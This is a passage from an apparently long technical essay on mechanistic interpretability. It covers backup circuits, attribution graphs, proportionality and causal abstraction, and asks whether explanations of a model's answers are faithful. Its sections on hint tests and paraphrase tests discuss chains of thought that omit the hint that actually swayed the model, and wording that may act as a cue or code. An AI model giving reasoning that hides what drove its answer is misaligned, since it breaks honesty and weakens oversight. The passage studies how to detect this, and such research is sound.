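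| OR | any one is enough | at most some | all of them | one |
| ADDER | each adds its own share | all of them | all of them | all of them |

They therefore run both searches and classify connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.

In the OR row, a circuit can score well on faithfulness without being a faithful explanation. When two connections are both active and either is enough to produce the output, a search for the smallest circuit keeps one and drops the other. Which one it keeps may depend only on the order of the tests. The dropped connection was still an actual cause, as much as the one that was kept, just as both fires were causes in the earlier example.

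A perfect backup can lead to a worse mistake. Suppose the search tests the primary component first by removing it. The backup takes over and the output stays the same, so the search discards the primary for good. Removing the backup would now change the output, so the search keeps it. The resulting circuit gets the right answer using a component that did nothing on the original run.

Chen and colleagues tried three ways of finding circuits in GPT-2 small, on name completion and two other tasks. Circuits found with both noising and denoising reproduced the output about as well as circuits of the same size found with noising alone. But removing the circuits found with both methods damaged the model more, which suggests that they contained more of the redundant connections. Removing a single connection from a supposed OR gate changed the output little.

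This is some evidence for the simultaneous redundancy that Mueller could not yet cite. However, it comes from a small model, and the classification depends on how many connections each search keeps. If one search is stricter than the other, some ADDER connections will look like AND or OR connections.

### Completeness and the original run

To catch missing components, Wang and colleagues added a second criterion, *completeness*. A complete circuit should resemble the full model even after damage. If C is the circuit, M the full model, K any set of components in the circuit, and F the average margin, then this gap should be small for every K:

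| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

Their circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, such as the name movers. But a search designed to find failures found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

Chen and colleagues instead call a circuit complete if the model performs badly without it. The smallest complete circuit then needs only one connection from each AND gate, because removing one is enough to disable the gate. It therefore leaves out other connections that were necessary for the answer, whereas the smallest faithful circuit leaves out redundant causes.

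Gong and colleagues use a narrower version of the first definition. They remove the name movers from both the full model and the circuit, then compare how much the margin falls in each. The difference was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for the circuit with the documented backups, and 0.24 after they added the eight heads that ranked highest in conditional co-ablation. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal gave the lowest difference, 0.18, but knocking out those heads matched the effect of knocking out the real backups much less well. So a low difference doesn't guarantee that the circuit contains the right components.

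Wang and colleagues motivate completeness with a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which would be enough to produce the answer. An explanation that names only one of them leaves out an actual cause, so it deserves a worse score. But a circuit also scores worse for leaving out a backup that was idle. The idle backup did not cause the answer on that run, just as Billy's throw did not cause the bottle to shatter, so a faithful explanation should not cite it as a cause.

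Someone who wants to predict how the damaged model will behave needs to know about the backup. For example, a developer who disables the name movers to stop the model from completing names will find that it can still do so. Gong and colleagues conclude that a causal explanation of a self-repairing model must describe how responsibility shifts when a circuit is disrupted. That is right for an explanation of what the model can do, but an explanation of why it answered "Mary" on one occasion doesn't need to describe that shift.

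The documented backups in GPT-2 small fall between the two cases because they weren't fully idle. They normally added 0.57 to the margin, so a faithful account could list them as minor contributors. It should not credit them with the 1.68 they add when the name movers are missing.

### Waking a dormant route

Experiments can also make an idle component look like a cause. To avoid missing redundant causes, Mueller recommends injecting high activations into inactive components and keeping any that produce the behaviour. This is a good way to find everything that *could* produce an answer, but an idle backup would pass the test even though it contributed nothing on the run we want to explain.

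Denoising avoids this mistake if it restores a component's output, but not necessarily if it restores what the component needs in order to work. Let S be 1 if the primary route receives its input, and let B be 1 if the backup has what it needs. R₁ and R₂ are 1 if the primary and the backup, respectively, supply the name, and A is 1 if the model gives the right answer:

R₁ = S
R₂ = B and not R₁
A = R₁ or R₂

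On the original run, S and B are both 1, so the primary supplies the name and the backup stays idle. On the altered prompt, S and B are both 0, and the model doesn't give the answer. Three patches to the altered run have different results:

| Value restored from the original run | Primary | Backup | Right answer restored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | active | idle | yes |
| R₂ = 0 | idle | idle | no |
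| B = 1 | idle | active | yes |

The last patch gives the backup the input it needs while the primary is still off, so the backup turns on and supplies the name. This produces the answer by a route that the original run never used, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from it that B helped to cause the original answer.

The remedy is the same as for ablation. The researcher can repeat the patch while holding the backup's output at its original value of 0. If the answer no longer returns, the first patch worked by activating the backup. Researchers have a reason to look for backups even if they only want to explain a single run, because they can't hold a component's output fixed until they know the component exists.

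## What attribution graphs show and leave out

Removing a component from a network can cause a backup component to take over, which hides what the removed component did on the original run. Researchers can build an attribution graph without removing anything, by calculating how much each active feature added to later features and to the output in a single run.

### How researchers build a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the Dallas graph. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, researchers at several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method.

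In each layer of a language model, a block of neurons processes the information that attention heads have gathered at each position in the text. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a *replacement model*, which keeps the attention heads but uses features instead of neurons. It learns to reproduce the output of every block of neurons with only a few features active at a time. Their largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

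The imitation is far from perfect. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones. So the researchers adapt the replacement to each prompt they want to explain:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, along with the factors it uses to rescale its activations. They freeze both at the recorded values.
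2. They add an *error term* at each layer and position, equal to the gap between what the neurons produced and what the features produce. The adapted model's output now matches the original's exactly.
3. They draw a node for each token in the prompt, each active feature, each error term and each likely next token.
4. They draw an edge from each node to the later features and outputs that it feeds directly.
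5. They prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

The weight of an edge is:

activation of the source × strength of the connection to the target

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns and normalization factors fixed, so a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. The feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. To measure a node's influence, they ignore the signs of the edges and scale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. They then multiply the scaled weights along every path from the node to the output and add up the results. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Because the signs are ignored, a feature that strongly suppressed the answer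 counts as influential and can stay in the graph.

### How much of the computation a graph covers

Error terms feed into features, but nobody can label the error terms or trace what produced them. On some prompts they dominate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware, with the request written in scrambled letters, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

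Two scores measure the problem:

- *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens, not from error terms. Nodes with more influence on the output get more weight.
- *Replacement* is the share of the influence on the output that we can trace back to the prompt's tokens through features alone.

The replacement score is stricter because it excludes any path that includes an error term. If every node got 80% of its input from features, only about half of the influence would trace back through features alone over three steps (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

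*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values for two small open models. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) scores a graph of the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

| Graph | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model, one example | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, typical values | 0.95 | 0.8 |
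| Gemma-2-2B, 458 features chosen by a program | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 21 features chosen by people | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The Gemma scores aren't comparable with the others, since they treat every feature outside the selection as unexplained.

A high score shows that features account for most of the replacement model's computation on that prompt. It doesn't show that the original model computes the answer in the same way, and it doesn't explain the attention patterns, which the method treats as given. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the graph will be informative. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

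### What an edge means

Suppose an edge of weight 0.8 runs from a Dallas feature to a Texas feature. The Dallas feature then contributed 0.8 to the Texas feature's total input. Equivalently, if we set the Dallas feature to 0 and held attention and every other feature at their actual values, the Texas feature's input would fall by 0.8. An edge is therefore a graded version of Halpern's modified test, with everything else in the witness set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, likewise describes an edge as the direct influence of one feature on another for a specific input.

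This makes graphs better than ablation at handling redundancy. If two features each supply enough input to activate a third, both get an edge to it. An idle backup has an activation of 0, so its edge is 0 however strong its connection, and it doesn't appear in the graph. A researcher can therefore leave a backup like Billy's throw out of the explanation without first finding it and holding it fixed.

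The advantage applies only to features, because these graphs have no nodes for attention heads. An edge between two positions in the text sums what all the heads carried from one to the other. In GPT-2 small, the edges from "Mary" to the output would combine what the name mover heads copied with the little that the backup heads normally add. The total would be correct for the original run, but we couldn't tell from it how much each head contributed.

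Leaving out inactive features can also hide causes, since a feature's inactivity can affect the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and topics suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the Jordan features keep the "can't answer" features off, just as the fighter plane protected the bomber. If the model would otherwise have declined to answer, the suppression is a but-for cause of the answer. Yet the graph has no edge for it, because the suppressed features have no nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could add them only after comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

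### Contributions that don't change whether a feature fires

An edge measures a contribution to a feature's input, which is different from making the feature fire. Suppose a target feature fires if its total input is at least 1.0, and it receives 1.0 from feature A, 1.0 from B and 0.1 from C. All three edges are positive, and the total is 2.1.

Under the NESS test, A and B each caused the target to fire, because either was enough. C didn't, because it isn't a necessary part of any sufficient set. Any set that contains A or B is sufficient without C, and C alone is not enough. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition counts A and B jointly as a cause and excludes C. The 2001 and 2005 versions can count C as a cause if we may suppose that A is 0 and B is 0.95, so that C determines whether the target fires. They count Jane's half-dose of poison as a cause for the same reason.

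C did affect how strongly the target fired. An active feature passes on its whole input, so the target's activation was 2.1 and would have been 2.0 without C. That makes C a but-for cause of the exact value. Whether C belongs in an explanation therefore depends on whether anything later in the network responds to a difference of 0.1.

In other circumstances, the same small edge can be decisive:

| Inputs to the target | Total | Total without the 0.1 | Effect of the 0.1 |
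|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.0, still fires | a slightly stronger activation |
| 0.95 and 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.95, doesn't fire | the target fires |
| 1.0, 0.1 and −0.05 | 1.05 | 0.95, doesn't fire | the target fires despite the negative input |

In the second row, C supplies less than a tenth of the input, so pruning might remove its edge even though the target would not have fired without it. A researcher could avoid this mistake by subtracting each edge in turn from the target's total before pruning and checking whether the rest still reaches the threshold. This would take only arithmetic, since the replacement model's thresholds and weights are known. The check would miss A and B in the first row, because the target still fires after subtracting only one of them, so the researcher would also have to subtract edges in groups.

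The model's final choice also has a threshold. If "Austin" is already far ahead of every other possible next word, a feature can increase that lead without affecting which word the model writes.

### Causes that redirect attention

A graph built with frozen attention can show what information moved between two positions in the text, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". In the graph, the main edge runs from the earlier "Sally" straight to the output. That is true but unhelpful, since the model could have copied many other words in the text. The model picked "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, and the graph leaves this out.

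Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover such cases. How much a head attends from one position to another depends on the features at both, so they split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one from each position. The heads that copied "Sally" attended to it partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, they suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the calculation that determines where those heads attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead.

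They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions.

Freezing attention is thus useful in some tests, as in Kang and colleagues' study of written sums, because it helps reveal causes that act through the content of the text. But we can find causes that act by directing attention only if we leave it free. A standard attribution graph always freezes attention, so it omits even some but-for causes. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention fixed in the experiments they used to check their graphs, so those experiments couldn't reveal these omissions. In 2026, Draye and colleagues still listed the problem as future work for their software.

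Attribution graphs are especially likely to leave out how a model chooses its answer to a multiple-choice question. When Haiku correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the original graph traced the answer back to the letter B in the list of options. Kamath and colleagues found that certain attention heads attend to whichever option carries "correct answer" features, and that changing these features changed the answer. They couldn't fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the earlier steps.

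Hint tests use questions of this kind. If a professor's remark leads a model to attend to option B, the standard graph might contain a strong edge from the letter B and none from the remark. Someone who used this graph to check whether a chain of thought had omitted the hint would wrongly conclude that the hint had not affected the answer.

### Paths that make no difference

The start of a path in an attribution graph may have made no difference to the end, even if every link in the path is real. The path from Dallas to Texas to Austin is therefore not enough to show that the model reasoned in those steps.

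Mueller illustrates this with an example from Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. We can write:

Duck = Boulder
Survive = Duck or not Boulder

A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck and, given the boulder, ducking caused the hiker to survive. But the boulder didn't cause the survival, because the hiker would also have survived if it had never moved. The but-for test, all three Halpern-Pearl definitions, CNESS and productive actual causation give this result. Lewis's original theory and plain NESS count the boulder as a cause, because they treat any chain of causal links as causation. Anyone who reads a path in an attribution graph as an explanation of the model's answer is implicitly using the same rule.

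A feature can similarly contribute to an answer without making a net difference to it. Suppose that feature X adds 1 to feature Y, Y adds 1 to the answer's score, and X also directly subtracts 1 from that score. If Y has no other inputs, removing X leaves the score unchanged, even though both steps on the path from X through Y to the answer are real contributions. If X and Y were the only inputs to the answer, the influence measure used for pruning would still give X the highest possible value. A careful reader could see the negative edge in this graph. But if X instead cancelled its own effect by shifting attention or suppressing a feature, the graph would show only the positive path.

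Mueller cites conditions from Halpern under which the first event in a chain is guaranteed to be a cause of the last. One version requires that the first event be able to bring about every possible value of the middle one, and that every path from first to last run through the middle. Mueller doubts that individual features often meet such conditions, because a large network contains so many paths. The Dallas graph fails the second requirement because it includes a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

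We therefore have to test the path as a whole. Lindsey and colleagues did this by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and those that promote "Austin", but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. The model then named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital. So Dallas affected the answer by determining which state's capital the model would name.

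The researchers' technique guaranteed part of this result by fixing the neurons' outputs up to a chosen layer, so that direct effects within those layers match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues explain that if A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically. The experiment mainly tests whether C and the output change too, which a chain of separate links can't establish.

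On average, the graphs do fairly well in such tests. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with those the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ordered all the effects correctly. But when a separate test applied the same disturbance to the replacement model and the original, the differences between their responses grew considerably from layer to layer. Long paths are therefore less trustworthy than short ones, even if their edges look just as strong.

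Mueller's example from a real network is Pythia 70M, a very small model that can continue a numbered list with 4 after 1, 2 and 3. Earlier researchers had mapped the circuit by keeping features that affected the output. They found a succession feature in layer 3, which promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained why it was active. Mueller repeated the search, looking for features that affected the succession feature's activation instead of the output. Features for particular numbers led to features for lists of numbers, then to features for increasing sequences, and eventually to the succession feature.

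Each link held locally, yet the original search had left out these earlier features. Their influence may have faded or cancelled out before it reached the output. They may instead be redundant, since several features detect the sequence and the rest may be enough if one is missing. Mueller didn't measure how removing the whole chain affects the output, so the example doesn't show which reason is correct. If it is redundancy, the earlier features jointly caused the answer and an explanation should include them.

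Mueller recommends keeping some of these local links, because otherwise an important feature seems to have no cause. Mueller also recommends reading each edge as a claim about only the two features it connects. Both recommendations seem right for building graphs, but to call a path the model's reasoning on a particular run, we also need evidence that changing its first step would have changed the answer *through* the steps in between. In the Dallas case, one could suppress the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their original activations. If this restored "Austin", the influence of Dallas ran mainly through Texas; if not, much of it took the direct route.

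### The same output by another mechanism

A more basic objection is that the graph describes the replacement model, which may not work like the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that matching outputs can't settle whether it does, because different mechanisms may give the same output in every test. They compare the replacement to a model organism in biology, from which we can learn about another species only to the extent that the two are alike. The error terms guarantee that the adapted replacement matches the original exactly on a given prompt, so that match is no evidence that the two work alike.

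Šekrst and Geld slightly overstate the problem when they describe outputs as the standard by which researchers judge the replacement model. Training also requires it to reproduce what the neurons contribute at every layer, which rules out many alternative mechanisms but not all of them, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. They asked their research model which country is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb. In a replacement model whose features each write to a single layer, Copenhagen features activated one another over a path of seven steps, and Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. In the replacement model used for most of their graphs, where a feature can write to many layers, the Copenhagen features collapsed into the first layer and the mutual reinforcement disappeared. If the original model contains that reinforcement, the simpler graph misdescribes how the model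 reached "Denmark".

The best reply is to intervene on the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the Texas features for California ones, Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld accept that this makes the check partly independent, because a graph of the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that don't occur. They add that the features still belong to the replacement model. The experiment shows that Haiku responds to a certain pattern of activity as if it meant California, but Haiku might not normally divide its activity into the same units.

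The strength of the interventions is another limitation. Setting a feature to 0 often changes the output too little, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. The but-for test requires only removing Texas, but these features are never negative on a normal run, so a negative value also pushes the model against Texas. The researchers also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Strong interventions can make a model reach an answer through a mechanism it wasn't using before the intervention.

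Birardi and Paulo gave Gemma-2-2B prompts about cities in the 49 states other than Texas. They suppressed the features for the original place and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, while leaving attention free to change. The model switched to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 states when they used the features their program selected. It switched for 38 when they used the 21 features people had selected for the Dallas graph, even though that selection's replacement score was only 0.30. Random features of the same number and in the same layers never caused the switch, and the features with the most influence in the graph caused it for at most six states. So the result depends on what the features represent, not just on the size of the disturbance.

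Birardi and Paulo's success rate is weaker evidence that the model reasons in two steps, through Texas, than the single example from Lindsey and colleagues, who changed only the state features in their swap. Birardi and Paulo counted a switch as successful if any of seven combinations of city, state and capital features produced it, and one of these changed only the capital. Amplifying features for "Austin" could make the model write "Austin" even if it never used the state.

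## How detailed a faithful explanation should be

An explanation can name a real cause but describe it in too much or too little detail. Suppose a model answers B because the prompt says that a Stanford professor favours B, and its chain of thought cites the professor's opinion. If the same remark from anyone would have had the same effect, this explanation is true but misleading. A developer who removes professors' remarks from the prompts will find that students' remarks still sway the model. An explanation should describe a cause in as much detail as the effect depends on and no more, a requirement philosophers call *proportionality*.

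### The pigeon and the red target

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the idea in 1992 with a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at red targets and only at red ones. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. Did she peck because the target was scarlet, because it was red, or because it was coloured? "Red" seems the best answer. Rubenstein (2024), in *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of the debate, sets out the two conditions behind this judgment:

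- A cause is *enough* for an effect if the effect would still have occurred had the cause been present without any given more specific version of it.
- A cause is *required* if no more general version of it would have done just as well without it.

Sophie would have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet, so being red is enough and being scarlet is not required. She wouldn't have pecked at a coloured target that wasn't red, so being red is required and being coloured is not enough.

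The but-for test doesn't distinguish between these descriptions. If the alternative is no target at all, Sophie doesn't peck, so "scarlet target", "red target" and "coloured target" all pass the test.

James Woodward, who analyses causation in terms of interventions, distinguishes two faults in causal claims in *Proportionality* (2021). *Falsity* is claiming a dependence that doesn't exist, and *omission* is leaving out one that does. The claim that Sophie pecks because a target is coloured is false, since she ignores blue targets. The claim that she pecks because it is scarlet omits that she would also peck at other reds.

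Woodward's 2010 version also ruled out differences in the cause that make no difference to the effect, a condition he later dropped. Kinney and Lombrozo (2021), in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, illustrate the change with a lamp controlled by a ten-position dial. Five positions turn the lamp on and five turn it off. On the later view, citing the dial's exact position is as proportional as citing an on-off switch, because both give full control of the lamp.

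The earlier version is the better guide for explaining a language model. A list of every activation on a run would satisfy the later version, because it would omit no dependence, but nobody could learn from the list why the model answered B.

### Measuring the fit in bits

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, turn the 2010 version into a number. They use *entropy*, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If X is the cause, set by intervention, and Y is the effect, then:

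misfit = [ H(Y | X) + H(X | Y) ] / H(X, Y)

The first term is how uncertain the effect remains once we know the cause, so it measures what the description misses. The second is how uncertain the cause remains once we know the effect, so it measures wasted detail. H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about both together. A misfit of 0 means that each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect, and 1 means that the description carries no information about the effect. Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz had proposed much the same idea in 2017, which was to look for causes that give as much information about the effect, and as little other information, as possible.

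Suppose Sophie sees one of four equally likely shades, two red (scarlet and crimson) and two blue (sky blue and navy). Whether she pecks is then one bit of information.

| Description of the target | Bits in the description | Bits about pecking | Bits missed | Bits wasted | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shade | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red or blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scarlet or not | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
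| Coloured (always true) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The exact shade takes two bits to state, but only one of them is relevant to whether Sophie pecks. The colour class gives only that bit. "Scarlet or not" distinguishes between two reds that Sophie treats alike, and it still leaves us unsure about the other targets, since she pecks at one in three of them. The colour class never gives more information about pecking than the exact shade does, so the advantage of a coarse description is its brevity.

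These numbers depend on how often each shade comes up. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) show in *Measuring Causal Specificity* that a related measure is undefined without a probability for each state of the cause. If scarlet came up 49% of the time and crimson only 1%, "scarlet or not" would miss just 0.07 bits and look nearly perfect. Hint tests can have the same weakness. If every endorsement in the test comes from a professor, "a professor endorsed B" and "someone endorsed B" must get the same score, because both are true in the same cases.

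The fit also depends on how finely we describe the effect. Gebharter and Eronen construct a case in which the coarse cause fits a coarse effect better and the fine cause fits a fine effect better. Similarly, inside a network, a small input can change a feature's exact activation without changing whether it fires. With a language model, we have to specify whether we are explaining the chosen option or its exact probability, because almost any rewording will shift the probability a little. Gebharter and Eronen expect such small differences to be common wherever a coarse state has many fine versions, so a test that allowed no shift would reject nearly every description a person could use.

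### Testing a description from both sides

The misfit score covers many cases, but we can also test a description of the cause on one run:

1. Keep the description true and vary the detail beneath it. The answer should stay the same. If it changes, the description is too broad.
2. Make the description false while changing as little else as possible. The answer should change. If it doesn't, the description is too narrow, or it names something that made no difference.

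Take a model that picks B whenever anyone in the prompt endorses B, and would otherwise have picked A.

| Description of the cause | Vary the detail | Make it false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor endorsed B | Another Stanford professor endorses B: still B | A student endorses B: still B | too narrow |
| Someone endorsed B | A student endorses B: still B | Someone endorses C instead: not B | fits |
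| Someone endorsed an option | Someone endorses C: not B | Nobody endorses anything: not B | too broad |

The second stage has to use near alternatives, such as the student. An ordinary hint test, which removes the hint altogether, can show that the hint mattered but not which feature of it mattered, so all three descriptions would pass.

We can ask the same question about a reasoning step. Did the answer depend on its wording or only on its content? Lanham and colleagues' paraphrase test covers only the first stage, so a chain that the model ignores would pass perfectly. The second stage needs a change of content, such as an inserted mistake. The two results have to be read together:

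| Same content, new wording | New content, similar wording | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays | Answer changes | The content mattered and the wording didn't |
| Answer stays | Answer stays | The step didn't matter, or a backup replaced it |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | "The content" is too broad, since some of the wording mattered too |
| Answer changes | Answer stays | The wording mattered, perhaps as a cue or a code |

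An explanation can also describe a step's content in more or less detail. One of the steps for 36 + 59 was "36 + 60 is 96, and one less is 95". If replacing it with another correct calculation still leads to 95, then the answer depended on the step's total and not on its method. In that case, the proportional explanation of the answer is that the step supplied the total. The rounding belongs instead in an explanation of how the model came to write that total.

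The second stage is a but-for test, so an experimenter has to hold any backup, such as the internal sum, at its original value.

### First the cause, then the detail

Proportionality should guide how we describe causes, but not which causes we pick. In the Suzy and Billy case, the bottle breaks if and only if at least one of them throws, so "Suzy or Billy threw" fits the shattering better than "Suzy threw", even though Billy's rock did nothing. Rubenstein's companion survey, *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, lists preemption and overdetermination among the serious problems for treating proportionality as a condition on causes. Likewise, in the standby run, "either the text or the network's own arithmetic supplied the total" fits the answer perfectly but includes a calculation that never took place.

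A distinction from Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, helps to separate the job of a theory of actual causation from the job of proportionality. Two variables are *distinct* if every combination of their values is possible, as with whether a road is wet and whether a driver is angry. They are *constrained* if some combinations are impossible. For example, a car can't travel at 50 mph without travelling at over 30 mph. The written step and the internal sum are distinct, so we need a theory of actual causation to choose between them. "A professor endorsed B" and "someone endorsed B" are constrained because they describe one event at two levels, so we can use proportionality to choose between them.

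Suppose that several Texas features were active on the Dallas prompt and each supplied enough input to produce "Austin". The answer depended on at least one Texas feature being active, so it is better to cite the group than any single member. According to Rubenstein, the philosopher Carolina Sartorio has suggested that proportionality rightly favours an either-or cause in some cases of overdetermination. The group should still contain only features that were active on the run. Adding an inactive backup would make the group fit what the answer depended on more closely, but it would make the explanation worse by citing a feature that did not contribute to the answer.

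The two-sided test also works for groups of features. A researcher can first move activity from one Texas feature to another, which should leave the answer "Austin" unchanged, and then from Texas features to California ones, which should change it. Lindsey and colleagues did the second step when they swapped Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first step would show whether the Texas features are interchangeable or whether the label "Texas" covers several things that the model treats differently.

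### Concepts that the chain doesn't mention

Groups of features also allow researchers to compare a chain of thought with the concepts active inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five open models, with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, answer questions from four collections. Each model answered once directly and once after a chain of thought, and the researchers kept the questions on which the two answers agreed. They broke down the model's activations at the answer position into features, treated each feature as a concept, and picked out those active on both passes. They then subtracted these shared concepts from the direct pass and measured the effect:

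Δp = probability of the answer before the removal − probability after it

Removing the shared concepts lowered the probability considerably. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features that were active on only one pass had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the disturbance. The results were similar when they removed features on the pass with the chain. But the amount of overlap between the two passes was a poor guide to causal importance. Questions with above-median overlap had an above-median Δp 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

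Δp therefore measures something that overlap doesn't. But when Wang and colleagues instead removed the same number of the most active features, chosen without regard to the chain, the effect was slightly larger than when they removed the shared concepts. The shared concepts clearly matter to the answer, though perhaps more because they are strongly active than because the chain also uses them. The test is also limited because it removes a whole group of concepts and doesn't vary the detail within any of them.

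That second gap affects their finding that chains sometimes omit causally important concepts. In one example, a passage describes the decline of folk art in Beijing, and Gemma-2-9B correctly concludes that folk culture needs protection. Some of the shared features match the chain's text about folk art in crisis. Another responds to Chinese names spelled in the Latin alphabet, and another to exam-style academic text.

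A faithful chain probably need not have mentioned the spelling of the names if the model would have given the same answer about folk art in Lisbon. The feature would then be part of how the network represented this particular passage, like the scarlet of Sophie's target, and the answer would depend on something more general. If moving the story to Lisbon did change the answer, the chain would have left out a real cause. An unmentioned concept is evidence against a chain only once someone has compared the answers in this way.

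### Causal abstraction

A coarse description of a whole computation needs a more systematic version of the test. Researchers call it *causal abstraction*, and Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, credit Geiger and colleagues (2025) with using it to put activation patching on a formal footing. The researcher writes a small causal model with a few meaningful variables and maps each variable to a group of activations in the network. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the small model could be:

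State = the state that contains City
Answer = the capital of State

An *interchange intervention* then makes the same swap in both systems:

1. In the small model, keep Dallas as the city but take the value of State from a prompt about Oakland. State becomes California, and the model predicts "Sacramento".
2. In the network, run the Dallas prompt but replace the activations mapped to State with their values from the Oakland prompt.
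3. Check whether the network also answers "Sacramento".

The researcher repeats this for many pairs of prompts. Swapping in activations from a prompt about Houston should leave the answer as "Austin", because State is still Texas even though the activations differ from those for Dallas. If the network behaves as the small model predicts on every swap, the small model is an abstraction of the network on those prompts.

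This procedure detects descriptions that are too broad. If the model treats Houston and Dallas differently in a way that affects the answer, the Houston swap will reveal the difference. The procedure doesn't detect unnecessary detail, because a complete list of the network's activations and equations would pass automatically. Researchers therefore also have to prefer the simplest description that passes.

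Even then, a successful match doesn't establish that the network works as described. Sun and Toneva (2026) call it necessary but not sufficient in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, citing earlier work which found that one algorithm can fit several circuits and that several algorithms can fit one circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues show that a circuit's fine detail can mislead. They had five Pythia models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, continue a repeated sequence. After "A B C D … A B C", the next item should be D. They drew the items from four bands of words, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and ran an automated circuit search three times for each of these five sets in each model. The 75 circuits differed from band to band, and those for rare words were larger, so each band seemed to have its own mechanism.

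Further tests didn't support that. Connections found only for one band also improved performance on the others. In every model above the smallest size, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions showed that the model's internal representations were also interchangeable between bands. Repeating the search within a single band also produced different circuits. To check their method, the researchers trained small networks to follow two rules that did use different components, and the same tests detected the difference.

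"The model copies what followed last time" is thus closer to a proportional explanation than a list of one circuit's connections. Like "scarlet or not", the list fails in two ways. It includes connections that another search would have replaced without loss, and it may leave out redundant connections that were just as active. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared performance across many prompts, so their results don't show which connections carried the information on any particular run. They also didn't test for differences at the level of single text positions or features within a component.

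The way the researchers score a circuit can hide all of this. If they keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the connections that the search selected, accuracy rises by as much as 85 percentage points, but the circuit they test is then much larger than the one they report.

A coarse label can also cover different mechanisms. Sun and Toneva compare networks without first describing their algorithms. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, and check whether the internal activity of one network can be told apart from that of the other's variants. A score of 1 means it can't. They tried this on networks built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks that sorted the list first, in one of four ways, averaged 0.43 when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with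 networks that counted duplicates. On the name completion task, comparisons within the GPT-2 and Pythia families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, and comparisons between the families averaged 0.13. "It copies the name that wasn't repeated" describes what both families do, but it is too broad for someone who wants to know how they do it, or who needs to predict what will happen when a component fails.

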